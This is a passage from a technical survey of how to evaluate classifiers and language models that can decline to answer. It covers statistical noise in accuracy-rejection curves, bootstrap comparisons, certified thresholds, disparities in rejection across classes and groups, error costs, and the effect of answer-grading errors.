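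Compute also belongs in the comparison. Hofman and colleagues report that training on ImageNet took about three hours for a single model and 25 hours for an ensemble. An ensemble also has to run several networks on every input. A buyer can choose the ensemble without knowing why it performs better, but a developer trying to match it with less compute needs to know. A larger single network might be enough if the advantage comes from higher accuracy, while a confidence score that takes less compute might be enough if it comes from better ranking.

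## Checking that a difference between curves is real and will last

An accuracy-rejection curve becomes less reliable from left to right, because fewer predictions remain to measure accuracy on. With 1,000 test items and a rejection rate of 95%, 50 predictions remain. If 45 of them are right, the observed accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042

or about four percentage points. An exact 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 78% to 97%. For the same observed accuracy, the standard error would be 0.9 points with no rejection, 1.3 points at 50% rejection and 2.1 points at 80%.

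This formula can understate the uncertainty in two ways. If all 50 remaining predictions are right, it gives a standard error of zero, although a true accuracy of 94% would produce that result about one time in twenty. It also doesn't account for the cut-off falling at a slightly different confidence in another test sample. Including this variation raises the standard error in the first example from 4.2 to 5.1 points if predictions near the cut-off are only 70% accurate.

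### Why neighbouring points move together

The accuracy at 94% rejection is calculated from 60 predictions, and 50 of those are also used to calculate the accuracy at 95%. If accuracy were the same throughout the ranking, the correlation between the two points would be √(50/60), or 0.91. The points from 80% to 95% rejection therefore provide few independent comparisons, even if one curve stays above the other throughout that range.

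A single confident error also affects many points on the curve, as *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out. An error ranked tenth in confidence among 1,000 predictions lowers accuracy at 991 points. The drop is two percentage points when 50 predictions remain and one when 100 remain, which is enough to open a visible gap between two curves.

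*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* compares a single network with an average of two networks on 917 images. The single network makes its first error once coverage passes 18.3%, and the pair makes its first at 72.8%. The gap is large, but each figure depends on where one wrong prediction ranks.

### Noise in relative accuracy improvement

RAI divides by A(0), which is also an estimate. When base accuracy is low, a small error in A(0) can change RAI substantially. For a classifier that is right on 18% of 1,000 questions, the standard error of A(0) is 1.2 percentage points, or nearly 7% of its value. If retained accuracy were 40%, RAI would be about 120%, and an error of that size in A(0) alone would move it by about 15 points.

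Part of this noise cancels because the kept predictions count towards both accuracies. Suppose 10% rejection raises accuracy from 70% to 75% on 1,000 items, an RAI of 7.1%. The standard error of the RAI is about 0.7 points if both accuracies come from the same items, and about 3.0 points if A(0) comes from a separate test set of the same size. At 95% rejection, the two accuracies share few items, so little noise cancels, but this matters less because the noise in A(r) is much larger than the noise in A(0).

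### A paired bootstrap for two curves

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between test sets by drawing many new samples from the one available. To compare two classifiers, or two confidence scores, on the same test items:

1. Record the confidence and correctness of both systems' predictions on each of the n items.
2. Draw n items at random with replacement, keeping the two systems' records for each item together.
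3. Sort each system's predictions again by its own confidence score, averaging over ties, and recompute A(0), A(r), the area and RAI.
4. Subtract one system's values from the other's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Sorting again in step 3 includes the variation in the cut-off, and recomputing A(0) includes the noise in RAI's denominator.

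Keeping the records together matters because classifiers tend to fail on the same items. Suppose one classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 items and another on 880, with 30 items that only the first gets right and 10 that only the second gets right. If the analyst treats the two results as independent, the difference of two percentage points has a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be chance. Comparing the classifiers item by item reduces the standard error to 0.6 points, which makes the difference convincing.

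Gogulapati used a paired bootstrap to compare the failure AUROC of several scores for one image classifier. Entropy scored slightly higher than top-class probability, but the interval for the difference, −0.00002 to 0.0007, includes zero, so the test doesn't establish a difference between them. Adding a third signal, the distance between an image's internal features and the average for its predicted class, lowered failure AUROC by 0.042 (interval 0.035 to 0.049).

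The resampling has to keep related examples together. The mass-spectrum test set in *When should we trust the annotation?* has 17,556 spectra but only 2,998 molecules, and predictions for spectra of the same molecule are likely to be right or wrong together. Drawing single spectra instead of whole molecules would ignore this and make the interval too narrow.

An interval at one rejection rate is valid only if the analyst chose that rate before seeing the curves. For a claim about the whole curve, the analyst can measure how far the difference in each resample is from its original value at every rate, in standard errors at that rate, and record the largest distance. The 95th percentile of these 2,000 distances is the number of standard errors to allow on either side of the difference curve. The bootstrap fails at extreme rejection rates if all the kept predictions are right, because resampling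 them can't produce an error. An exact binomial interval is better there.

### Test items, training runs and datasets

Resampling test items shows whether one trained classifier would beat another on more items of the same kind, but not whether the result would hold if the classifiers were retrained. Gogulapati trained the network only once, so even the clear drop in performance from adding the distance signal might not recur in another training run.

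To measure how much the difference between two methods varies across training runs, a researcher trains each method several times and looks at the spread of the differences. If every run uses the same test items, more runs will not remove the chance variation that comes from the choice of items. Randomly resampling both runs and items accounts for both sources of variation.

Showing that a gain holds for models in general requires testing a sample of models. *Operadic consistency* (2026), which tests a signal for detecting reasoning failures in language models, reports average paired differences in AUARC across models, with bootstrap intervals. Resampling models shows how much a gain varies from model to model. To estimate how precisely the gain is known for a single model, one resamples the questions instead.

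Variation between datasets is often the largest obstacle to identifying the best method. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) compares nine confidence scores on 11 datasets. Some are robustness scores, which measure how much a classifier's learned probabilities could change before its prediction changes. Others measure uncertainty, in some cases by retraining the classifier ten times on resampled data. The table gives mean accuracy in percent for four of the scores with generative forests, which are related to random forests.

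| Rejection rate | Robustness (total variation) | Total uncertainty, ten models | Disagreement among the ten | Top-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.96 | 84.06 | 83.68 | 83.81 |
| 25% | 86.54 | 86.54 | 85.68 | 85.25 |
| 75% | 89.77 | 88.72 | 89.87 | 84.21 |
| 90% | 90.52 | 87.82 | 91.73 | 81.44 |
| AUARC | 0.880 | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.842 |

The robustness score has the highest area of the nine scores but never leads alone at any of the four rates. Total uncertainty leads at 10%. Disagreement is one of the weaker scores at 10% but leads at 75% and 90%. With a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class, total uncertainty leads at the two lower rates and a different robustness score leads at the two higher ones.

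Some of these differences may be noise. The best and worst of the nine scores differ by only 0.43 points at 10% rejection. No test set had more than 500 items, so at 90% rejection each run left at most 50 predictions. Averaging over ten runs helps, but the runs reuse many of the same records. There are also few datasets. In a head-to-head comparison on 11 of them, one score would have to win on at least ten for a sign test to reach the usual 5% level. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best score, which seems right. The collapse of top-class probability at high rejection rates is much larger than the other differences and deserves more weight.

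### Bias in the measured area

With few test items, the measured AURC can also be wrong on average. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* defines the AURC that an unlimited test set would give. This AURC weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where G is the fraction of inputs with lower confidence. The weight grows without limit towards the top of the ranking, but in a sample the most confident prediction has only 2.9 times the average weight among ten items and 7.5 times among 1,000. On average, the sample weights are too low for the most confident predictions and too high for the less confident ones.

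A useful confidence score puts most errors among the less confident predictions, so the measured AURC tends to be too high and the AUARC too low. An example shows by how much. Suppose the chance of an error rises in a straight line from zero for the most confident input to 40% for the least confident. The true AURC is 0.100, and the average measured value is

0.100 × (n + 3) / (n + 1)

The value is 0.118 for ten items, 0.102 for 100 and 0.1002 for 1,000. The paper also studies a second estimator, whose slightly smaller weights give 0.108 for ten items.

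In this example, the bias with 100 items is 0.002 and the standard error is about 0.03, so chance variation matters far more for a single test set. Bias becomes important when a researcher averages areas from many small batches or folds, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias.

The paper proves that the error of both estimators shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n), up to a constant factor, where n is the number of items. Going from 100 items to 10,000 reduces that bound by a factor of about seven. The paper also tested the estimators on image and text classifiers by splitting test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 items and comparing each batch's estimated area with the area for the whole set. Both estimators got closer to the whole-set area as the batches grew. SELE, an older approximation designed as a lower bound on AURC that is easy to use in training, stayed too low.

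### Pooling cross-validation folds

The Pap smear study used cross-validation and computed the AURC both by averaging the areas of five folds and by pooling all the predictions into one ranking.

| System | Mean of five folds | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Average of two networks | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

The pair's AURC is 52% lower than the single network's if the folds are averaged, and 72% lower if the same predictions are pooled. The study attributes the discrepancy to temperature scaling, which it fitted separately in each fold.

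Differences in confidence scale between folds can change the pooled AURC. For example, if two folds each have five predictions and only the least confident one in each is wrong, each fold has an AURC of 0.040. If every confidence in the first fold is higher than every confidence in the second, pooling puts the errors in fifth and tenth place, and the AURC rises to 0.095. If the scales match, the errors land in the last two places and the AURC falls to 0.031. Pooling can therefore move the area in either direction, partly because a longer list has less small-sample bias.

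The pair had the lower area in all five folds, and the study's paired t-test across folds gave a p-value of 0.028. That test treats the folds as independent, but any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their images. The evidence is also thin because the single network made 31 errors in total, or about six per fold, so the size of the pair's advantage is uncertain.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) avoids the problem by computing each curve within a single fold of 1,000 images. It also keeps the folds separate when bootstrapping and never ranks raw uncertainties from different folds against each other.

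### A fixed threshold on changed inputs

An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy against the fraction of inputs rejected, so a curve drawn on new data doesn't show how a threshold chosen on earlier data would perform. When the inputs change, the same threshold can give a different rejection rate and a different accuracy.

The hypothetical 90% model from the discussion of RAI rejects 20% of its inputs at a threshold of 0.39 and is right on 95.4% of the rest. Suppose harder inputs lower its base accuracy to 60%, while the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions keep their old distributions. The same threshold now rejects 34% of inputs, and accuracy on the rest falls to 77%. It would fall further, to 71%, if the model rejected only 20% of the new inputs. The failure AUROC is 0.83 before and after the change, so a check of ranking quality alone would not detect the drop in accuracy.

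The change can be worse if the classifier is confident about unfamiliar inputs. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) distinguish inputs that look different but belong to a known class from inputs whose true class is not among the available labels. Any answer the classifier gives for the second kind is wrong. They compute coverage and selective risk on the mixture of inputs that a system meets in use, and their experiments compare confidence scores by drawing curves on such mixtures. They leave choosing a threshold from calibration data to future work.

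In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) varied the amount of shift directly. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 artificial examples, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the training distribution replaced by a random one, and tested them on 1,000 examples from the original distribution. They drew curves for 100 training sets per combination. The curves for five uncertainty scores fell as the training data became scarcer or more distorted. The curves for two robustness scores varied less between training sets and stayed relatively high, dropping considerably only with 25 examples and 40% replacement. This is good evidence about ranking for one simple classifier on artificial data, but the curves are based on rejecting a given fraction of examples, so they don't measure what happens to a fixed threshold.

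### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A developer could choose the threshold with the highest coverage among those that meet a target error rate on validation data. On new data from the same source, the true error rate would often exceed the target, because the chosen threshold may have met it by luck. *When should we trust the annotation?* and Gogulapati both replace the observed error rate with an upper bound:

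1. Fix the classifier, the confidence score and the procedure for searching thresholds, and set aside labelled calibration data.
2. At each candidate threshold, count the accepted predictions and the errors among them.
3. Compute the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
4. Tighten the standard of plausibility to allow for the number of thresholds examined.
5. Among the thresholds whose bound meets the target, choose the one that accepts the most predictions. If there is none, answer nothing.

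Gogulapati's entropy threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images, and 15 of those predictions were wrong, an error rate of 1.8%. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 2.7%. Gogulapati allowed for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, which raised the bound to 4.0%, still within the 5% target. The same threshold accepted 84.8% of 10,000 test images, and 2.05% of those predictions were wrong.

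The guarantee costs coverage, especially when labels are scarce. The table gives the percentage of test images accepted at the 5% target.

| Confidence score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8 | 80.6 | 84.8 |
| Top-class probability, entropy and distance | None certified | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| Distance alone | None certified | None certified | 62.0 |

Even a threshold with no calibration errors must accept at least 171 images before its bound falls below 5%, so with only 250 images the ranking must be good for any threshold to qualify. With 1,000 images, the 5% guarantee still reduced coverage by at least nine percentage points, since a looser entropy threshold accepted 94.0% of the test images with an error rate of 4.45%.

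The mass-spectrum study uses a method called selection with guaranteed risk, which finds a threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With about 8,800 calibration spectra, it examines at most 14 thresholds, so the correction is much smaller. The method set thresholds on one half of the test set with a permitted failure probability of 0.1%, and the error rate on the other half stayed below every target. When a prediction counted as correct if the true molecule was among the top 20 candidates, the system could answer up to 87% of spectra at a target error rate of 50%. That target is lenient, since the error rate without rejection was about 52%. When only the top candidate counted, the system could answer only a small share of the spectra.

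Both guarantees concern the average error rate on accepted inputs, so any particular answer can still be wrong. They also assume that calibration examples and future inputs are independent draws from the same population. If spectra of one molecule appear in both the calibration and evaluation halves, the test is easier than one on new molecules, and the binomial bound counts related spectra as independent. When the population changes, as in the example where accuracy fell from 95.4% to 77%, a guarantee based on the old data no longer applies.

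If the rejection rate rose from 20% to 34%, the operator would have a warning without any new labels. But errors could also increase while the rejection rate stayed steady, because confident errors aren't rejected. To detect those, the operator can check a random sample of accepted answers. In a sample of 100, they would expect about five errors before the change and 23 after it. A new guarantee then requires labelled examples from the new population.

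## When overall accuracy hides the errors that matter

Suppose a screening model classifies 950 healthy patients and 50 ill ones. It detects 20 of the ill patients, misses the other 30, and wrongly flags 20 healthy patients as ill, so its base accuracy is 95%. It then rejects its 100 least confident predictions.

| Patients | Before rejection | Rejected | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, found | 20 | 20 | 0 |
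| Ill, missed | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Healthy, correct | 930 | 40 | 890 |
| Healthy, false alarm | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Retained accuracy rises to 890/900, or 98.9%. RAI is 4.1%, out of a possible 5.3% at this base accuracy, and the error rate falls by 78%. Yet all 900 answers are "healthy", so the model now misses every ill patient it gives an answer for. A program that ignored the patients' data could have given the same answers.

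How bad this is depends on what happens to the rejected patients, which does not affect the accuracy-rejection curve. If doctors examine all 100 and make no mistakes, the clinic finds 40 of the 50 ill patients instead of 20. If the rejected patients wait months for an appointment, the delay affects 80% of the ill and 6% of the healthy.

### Why rejection falls on the rare class

Even when its probabilities are exact, a confidence score can lead a model to reject the patients who might belong to a rare class. If 5% of patients are ill, the odds of illness before any test are 1 to 19. A test result that is 19 times as common among the ill as among the healthy raises the probability of illness to 50%. This is the lowest possible confidence when there are two classes, so the model rejects that patient first. A result that is 19 times as common among the healthy gives a 99.7% probability of health.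 Chow's rule minimises the total number of errors, and when one class is rare, it does so largely by rejecting the patients who might belong to that class.

Pugnana and Ruggieri (2023), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, found the same pattern in credit data. The task was to predict which of 37,500 borrowers would get into financial distress within two years; 6.7% did. Under the usual rule of rejecting the borrowers with the lowest top-class probabilities, lowering the target coverage from 99% to 75% raised accuracy from 94.2% to 98.0% and reduced the share of distressed borrowers among those accepted from 6.3% to 2.1%. Predicting "no distress" for every accepted borrower would therefore have been right 97.9% of the time. These figures imply that the rule rejected about three quarters of the distressed borrowers and a fifth of the others.

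The model also became worse at ranking the accepted borrowers by risk. Its AUC, the probability that a random distressed borrower had a higher risk score than a random untroubled one, fell from 0.86 to 0.74. (This is the ordinary AUC, which compares the two classes, not failure AUROC.) Pugnana and Ruggieri's own method rejects a band of intermediate risk scores, chosen to raise the AUC. At 75% coverage, it had an AUC of 0.90 and kept the share of distressed borrowers at 6.7%, but its accuracy was 93.9%, almost the same as at 99% coverage. This method would look nearly useless on an accuracy-rejection curve, although a lender who ranks applicants by risk might well prefer it.

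Statistical guarantees can also hide errors on a rare class. Conformal prediction gives each input a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) tested it on 15 unbalanced data sets with a 90% target. With one cut-off for both classes, the sets contained the true label for only 30.5% of minority cases on average. A separate cut-off for each class raised this to 92.2%. A guarantee on the selective risk of all accepted inputs has the same weakness. The screening model could meet a 5% limit while missing every ill patient it accepted.

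### Precision-reject and recall-reject curves

Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, keep the horizontal axis of the accuracy-rejection curve and change the vertical one. Call the class that matters positive. Among the predictions kept at rejection rate r, let TP be the positives the model finds, FN the positives it misses and FP its false alarms. Then

precision(r) = TP / (TP + FP)

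recall(r) = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of positive cases found. The screening model's recall falls from 40% (20/50) to 0% (0/10). Its precision starts at 50% (20/40) and becomes undefined because no alarms remain.

The medical example has 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 102 benign and 45 malignant, each described by 32 steroid measurements from urine. The classifiers compare a new patient with a learned typical case of each class, and their confidence is high when the patient is much closer to one than to the other. When the system rejected at most 20% of patients, precision followed accuracy closely, but the recall curve had a different shape. At high rejection rates, accuracy kept rising while precision and recall fell.

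With tenfold cross-validation, each test fold held only about 15 patients, four or five of them with malignant tumours. At 80% rejection, about three patients remain in a fold, and often none will have a malignant tumour, so the difference in recall at moderate rejection rates is better evidence than the difference at 80%. Fischer and Wollstadt conclude that accuracy-rejection curves are unsuitable for unbalanced data. This goes too far, because the curve still gives the accuracy correctly and a user may need that as well.

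Recall among the kept cases can also be misleading. A system that rejected 49 of the 50 ill patients and correctly identified the other one would have a recall of 100%. Dividing by all 50 ill patients would lower the recall to 2%, but it would also count every rejected ill patient as a failure, even if a doctor then finds the illness. Readers therefore need both the recall among the kept cases and the rejection rate of the positive class.

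### Missed cases under different rejection rules

The choice of confidence score can change how many serious cases a system misses. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) compares ten scores for a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from retinal photographs. It treats two of the four grades as critical because patients with those grades require treatment. Its main measure, the critical miss rate, is the share of kept critical cases that the model labels as safe. The model analysed each photograph 30 times with different plausible network weights, and most of the scores use the disagreement between runs.

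| Score used for rejection | Missed at 80% coverage | Average over all coverages |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 43.9% | 63.9% |
| Variance of the critical grades' probabilities | 40.9% | 65.0% |
| Entropy | 40.1% | 60.4% |
| Mutual information | 33.9% | 43.6% |
| Variance divided by mean, critical grades | 30.2% | 28.5% |

Top-class probability, the natural choice for an accuracy-rejection curve, had the highest miss rate of all ten at 80% coverage. Its average miss rate over all coverages is even higher, so rejecting more patients must have raised the miss rate over much of the curve. The same pattern as in the screening example therefore occurs in real data.

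The best score takes the variance of each of the two critical grades' probabilities across the runs, divides it by twice that grade's mean probability, and uses the larger result. The division matters because a rare grade's probability has a lower maximum variance. If the mean is 6%, the variance cannot exceed 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.056, while at a mean of 50% it can reach 0.25. After the division, the limits are 0.47 and 0.25, so strong disagreement about a rare grade can count for more than disagreement about a common one.

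However, when Toure and Stephens produced the runs with dropout instead, this score's average miss rate rose to 41.9%, about the same as for mutual information. The lowest average with dropout was 19.7%, from a score that rises only when probability moves between a safe and a critical grade from run to run. A developer therefore has to test the candidates on the network that will be in use, rather than use this score by default. The miss rate also covers only the critical cases that a rule keeps. A rule that targets critical grades may lower it partly by sending more of those patients to doctors, so the comparison also needs each rule's rejection rate for critical patients.

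### When rejection widens the gap between groups

Errors can also concentrate in a group that is not defined by the true label alone. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five data sets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the correct label. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. Patients with fluid often already have a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

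Average accuracy rose with rejection on all five data sets. The group with the lowest base accuracy fared differently:

- In photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise hair colour and gender was the misleading cue, the worst group's accuracy fell as the network rejected more.
- On the X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it rose at some rejection rates and fell at others.
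- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% at 50% coverage. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the confidence of a prediction, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold τ rejects every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. A group's retained accuracy is therefore

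(share with margin ≥ τ) / (share with margin ≥ τ + share with margin ≤ −τ)

Suppose margins are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in two groups. The mean is 1 in the large group and −0.25 in the small group, which makes up a tenth of the population. The table shows the effect of a threshold of 1.

| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 84.1% | 40.1% | 79.7% |
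| Coverage at τ = 1 | 52.3% | 33.2% | 50.4% |
| Retained accuracy | 95.6% | 31.8% | 91.4% |

Raising the threshold removes the middle of each curve. In the large group, most of the remaining predictions are on the right-hand, correct side. The small group's curve is centred on the incorrect side, so its remaining predictions are mostly confident errors. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric curves of this kind, which include the normal distribution, accuracy rises with the threshold if base accuracy is at least 50% and falls if it is below that. For skewed curves, accuracy can rise or fall, as on the X-rays.

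To check whether some widening of the gap is unavoidable when one group starts out worse, Jones and colleagues built a reference for comparison. At each threshold, it keeps as many right and wrong answers as the real system, but draws them at random from all the right and all the wrong answers. In the bell-curve example, the reference matches the real system's overall accuracy of 91.4%, but the small group's accuracy rises to 64.5%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than their references on the worst group, because their confidence scores helped detect errors mainly in the groups that had few.

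As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, which brought the groups' accuracies before rejection closer together. Rejection then improved the worst group on every data set, at a rate close to the reference, although small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray data sets. This training requires group labels, which developers may not have. They also chose data sets on which networks were known to rely on misleading cues, so the results show that the problem can occur, but not how often.

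More recent work finds the same problem from other causes. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* made one class of CIFAR-10 rare and trained networks with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence a network. With stronger privacy protection, accuracy on the rare class fell, and the networks began to accept wrong predictions for that class before right ones. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises the concern that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. Both can be true, because a model may be unsure about a small group, which leads to a high rejection rate, or confidently wrong about it, which leads to a high error rate among the answers it keeps.

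### Errors with different costs

Separating errors by class is not enough when some errors within a class are more serious than others, as is often the case. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) proves that two systems can have the same accuracy and the same AURC even when one system's errors are more serious, because AURC weights each error only by its position in the ranking.

Model A's errors are in fourth, eighth and tenth place. Suppose the fourth has a loss of 2 and the eighth a loss of 50. Another system that makes the same predictions but swaps these two errors in its ranking has an identical accuracy-rejection curve. At 30% rejection, each system keeps only the error in fourth place, which has a loss of 2 in Model A and 50 in the other system. RAI, failure AUROC and the right-or-wrong form of AUGRC are also the same for both.

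Weighting each error in AURC by its cost helps, but Lei and colleagues show that this weighting ignores the value of right answers. Suppose one answer has a 10% chance of being right and an error cost of 0.1, while another has a 90% chance of being right and an error cost of 1. Their expected error costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so a cost-weighted AURC would keep the first answer over the second, although the first is far more likely to be wrong. If a right answer is worth 1, the expected values are 0.01 and 0.80, which favors the second answer.

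Their own measure starts from the value of each outcome. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer to question i costs Lᵢ, and refusing a question that has an answer costs C. (Refusing a question that has no answer also earns 1.) They average the total value over all coverages and rescale the result so that the worst possible system scores 0 and the best scores 1. If pᵢ is the probability that the answer is right, the system should give it when

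pᵢ ≥ (Lᵢ − C) / (1 + Lᵢ)

With C = 2, an error cost of 5 requires a probability of at least 50%, and an error cost of 50 requires at least 94%. The threshold therefore varies by input, so no single confidence cut-off is optimal. If all errors cost the same, the rule reduces to Chow's.

For UtilityBench, language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model turned these choices into a cost for each of 15,000 questions. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the ranking by cost had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking from 25 human judges. This supports the ranking more than the sizes of the costs, because Lei and colleagues set the scale themselves by giving the median question a cost of 2.

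They then compared 20 language models. Three answered between 60% and 61% of the answerable questions correctly but scored 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 on the new measure. Error costs may not fully explain this gap, because the three also differed in how often they refused unanswerable questions, from 82% to 90% of the time. The proof supports the measure more strongly than this comparison does.

### What a rejection should cost

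Rejection also has a cost, which is often harder to estimate than the cost of an error. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticizes cost-based methods for this reason and favors fixing the coverage instead. But a limit on rejections implies a price. Suppose a clinic can review three of five cases, and review would prevent expected losses of 9, 6, 4, 1 and 0.5. It should review the first three, and it would make the same choice at any price per review between 1 and 4. Lei and colleagues prove the general version, in which the price, called a *shadow price*, is the benefit of having capacity for one more rejection. A manager who knows the staff's capacity can therefore calculate the price instead of guessing it.

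An evaluator who is unsure what penalty to use can try a range of values. The ranking of the 20 language models changed little for penalties between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially at 16 and above. The default penalty of 2 would suit a hospital poorly, because it makes refusing an answerable question of median cost exactly as bad as getting it wrong, so even a wild guess is worth making.

Hanczar proposed plotting the cost of classification against the cost of rejection as an alternative to the error-reject curve, so that each classifier becomes a line. For a simple version using the screening model, let a missed illness cost 20, a false alarm 1 and a review ρ. The total cost is 30 × 20 + 20 × 1 = 620 without rejection and 200 + 100ρ with 100 rejections. Plotted against ρ, these are a flat line and a rising line that cross at ρ = 4.2, so rejection is worthwhile if a review costs less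 than 4.2. The plot shows directly when rejection is worthwhile, but it requires the ratio between the costs of a missed illness and a false alarm, which an accuracy-rejection curve implicitly sets to one.

The cost of a rejection should include any errors and delay that follow it. If doctors miss four of the 40 ill patients referred to them, the rising line starts at 280 and the crossing point drops to 3.4. Delay may also make rejection more costly for ill patients than for healthy ones. If doctors make no errors and each healthy patient reviewed costs 1, rejection stops being worthwhile once review and delay together cost more than 9 per ill patient.

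### Plotting rejections and errors by class and group

Beside the main curve, an evaluator should plot the rejection rate and the error rate of every class and every important group. All the plots should share the overall rejection rate as their horizontal axis, so that one vertical line shows what a single threshold does to everyone. Jones and colleagues present their results this way. For the screening model at 10% rejection, the plots would give these values:

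| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before rejection | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share rejected | 80% | 6.3% |
| Error rate among those kept | 100% | 0% |
| Kept errors as a share of the whole class | 20% | 0% |

The third row can mislead without the last. The error rate among the ill patients the model doesn't reject rises from 60% to 100%, while the share of all ill patients whom it wrongly declares healthy falls from 60% to 20%. A clinic with good doctors for the rejected cases would care most about the last row, and one with a long waiting list would also care about the second.

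Groups should combine the label with the attribute where possible. On the chest X-rays, a curve for all patients with fluid around the lungs would mix those with and without a tube, and could hide the failures among patients without one. Finer groups have fewer cases, so each point should be shown with its case count and a confidence interval. Missing all ten ill patients gives a 95% interval of 0% to 31% for the model's accuracy on such patients, which is wide but still rules out the 98.9% on the main curve.

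## Using the curves for language models that may decline to answer

An evaluator can grade an image classifier's answer by comparing it with the label. A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so the evaluator needs a rule for which answers count as correct. The evaluator can require an exact match with a reference answer, enough words in common with it, or a similar enough meaning, or can use another language model to grade the answers. Grading mistakes affect every point on the curve, including A(0).

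### How marking errors change the curve

Few researchers check the rule they use to mark answers. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. To judge answers, 26 papers used language models, 19 used word-overlap measures, 14 used exact or near-exact matching, and only six used people. Some papers used several methods. Of the 61 papers that marked answers automatically, 14 compared the marks with human judgements.

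Suppose a judge passes a fraction s of the right answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to confidence, the measured curve is

measured A(r) = f + (s − f) · A(r)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true rise in accuracy from 60% to 90% appears as a rise from 58% to 82%, and RAI falls from 50% to 41%. Even a perfect ranking would level off at 90%, so the system would seem unable to reach a target of 95%. Different confidence scores for the same model keep their order because the formula compresses all their curves in the same way.

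Marking mistakes that are related to confidence can reverse the order. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that answer length often creates such a link. Many papers mark answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words don't match, so it falls below the usual cut-off of 0.5 and is marked wrong. A common confidence score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, so it also tends to be lower for long answers. This makes the score appear to detect errors when it actually reflects length.

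For example, suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and 60% of each group are correct. If a grading rule marks half of the correct long answers wrong, measured accuracy is 60% for short answers, 30% for long ones and 45% overall. Rejecting all the long answers then appears to raise accuracy from 45% to 60%, an RAI of 33%, although true accuracy stays at 60%.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven marking rules, and also ranked the answers by length alone. Length was competitive with the uncertainty scores under rules based on shared words or similar meaning, but came last when language models did the marking. Language-model judges also agreed most closely with human marks on 450 of the answers. They therefore recommend such judges, but warn that using the same model to mark the answers and supply the confidence score could introduce a shared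 bias of its own. They measured failure AUROC, but an accuracy-rejection curve relies on the same marks, so biased marking affects it too.

Simple fixes to the overlap rule have their own weaknesses. If an evaluator scores only how much of the reference answer appears in the model's answer, length is no longer penalised, but a model can then pass by listing several possible answers. The prediction rejection ratio works with graded scores, so it needs no cut-off between right and wrong answers, but the scores can still favour short answers.

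Ilia and Aziz measured how far poor marking can distort a comparison. They ranked seven confidence scores by failure AUROC for four language models on three sets of 100 trivia questions, first using human marks and then using marks from automatic judges. The score that ranked first under human marks had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 under the best judges, but between 4.4 and 6.4 under the worst judges in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set. A random order would give an average rank of 4, so random marking mistakes probably don't explain the drop. In the other three combinations, the best score came from token probabilities and stayed near the top under the worst judges, with average ranks between 1.2 and 2.1. Poor judges therefore seem to share a bias with probability scores. Length may not fully explain this bias, since two of those three scores adjust for it.

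One remedy, from *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), is to combine the verdicts of several judges. Ilia and Aziz argue for checking the judge within the comparison. An evaluator can do this by marking a sample of answers by hand and seeing whether the confidence scores rank in the same order as they do under the judge's verdicts.

### Confidence from the model that answers

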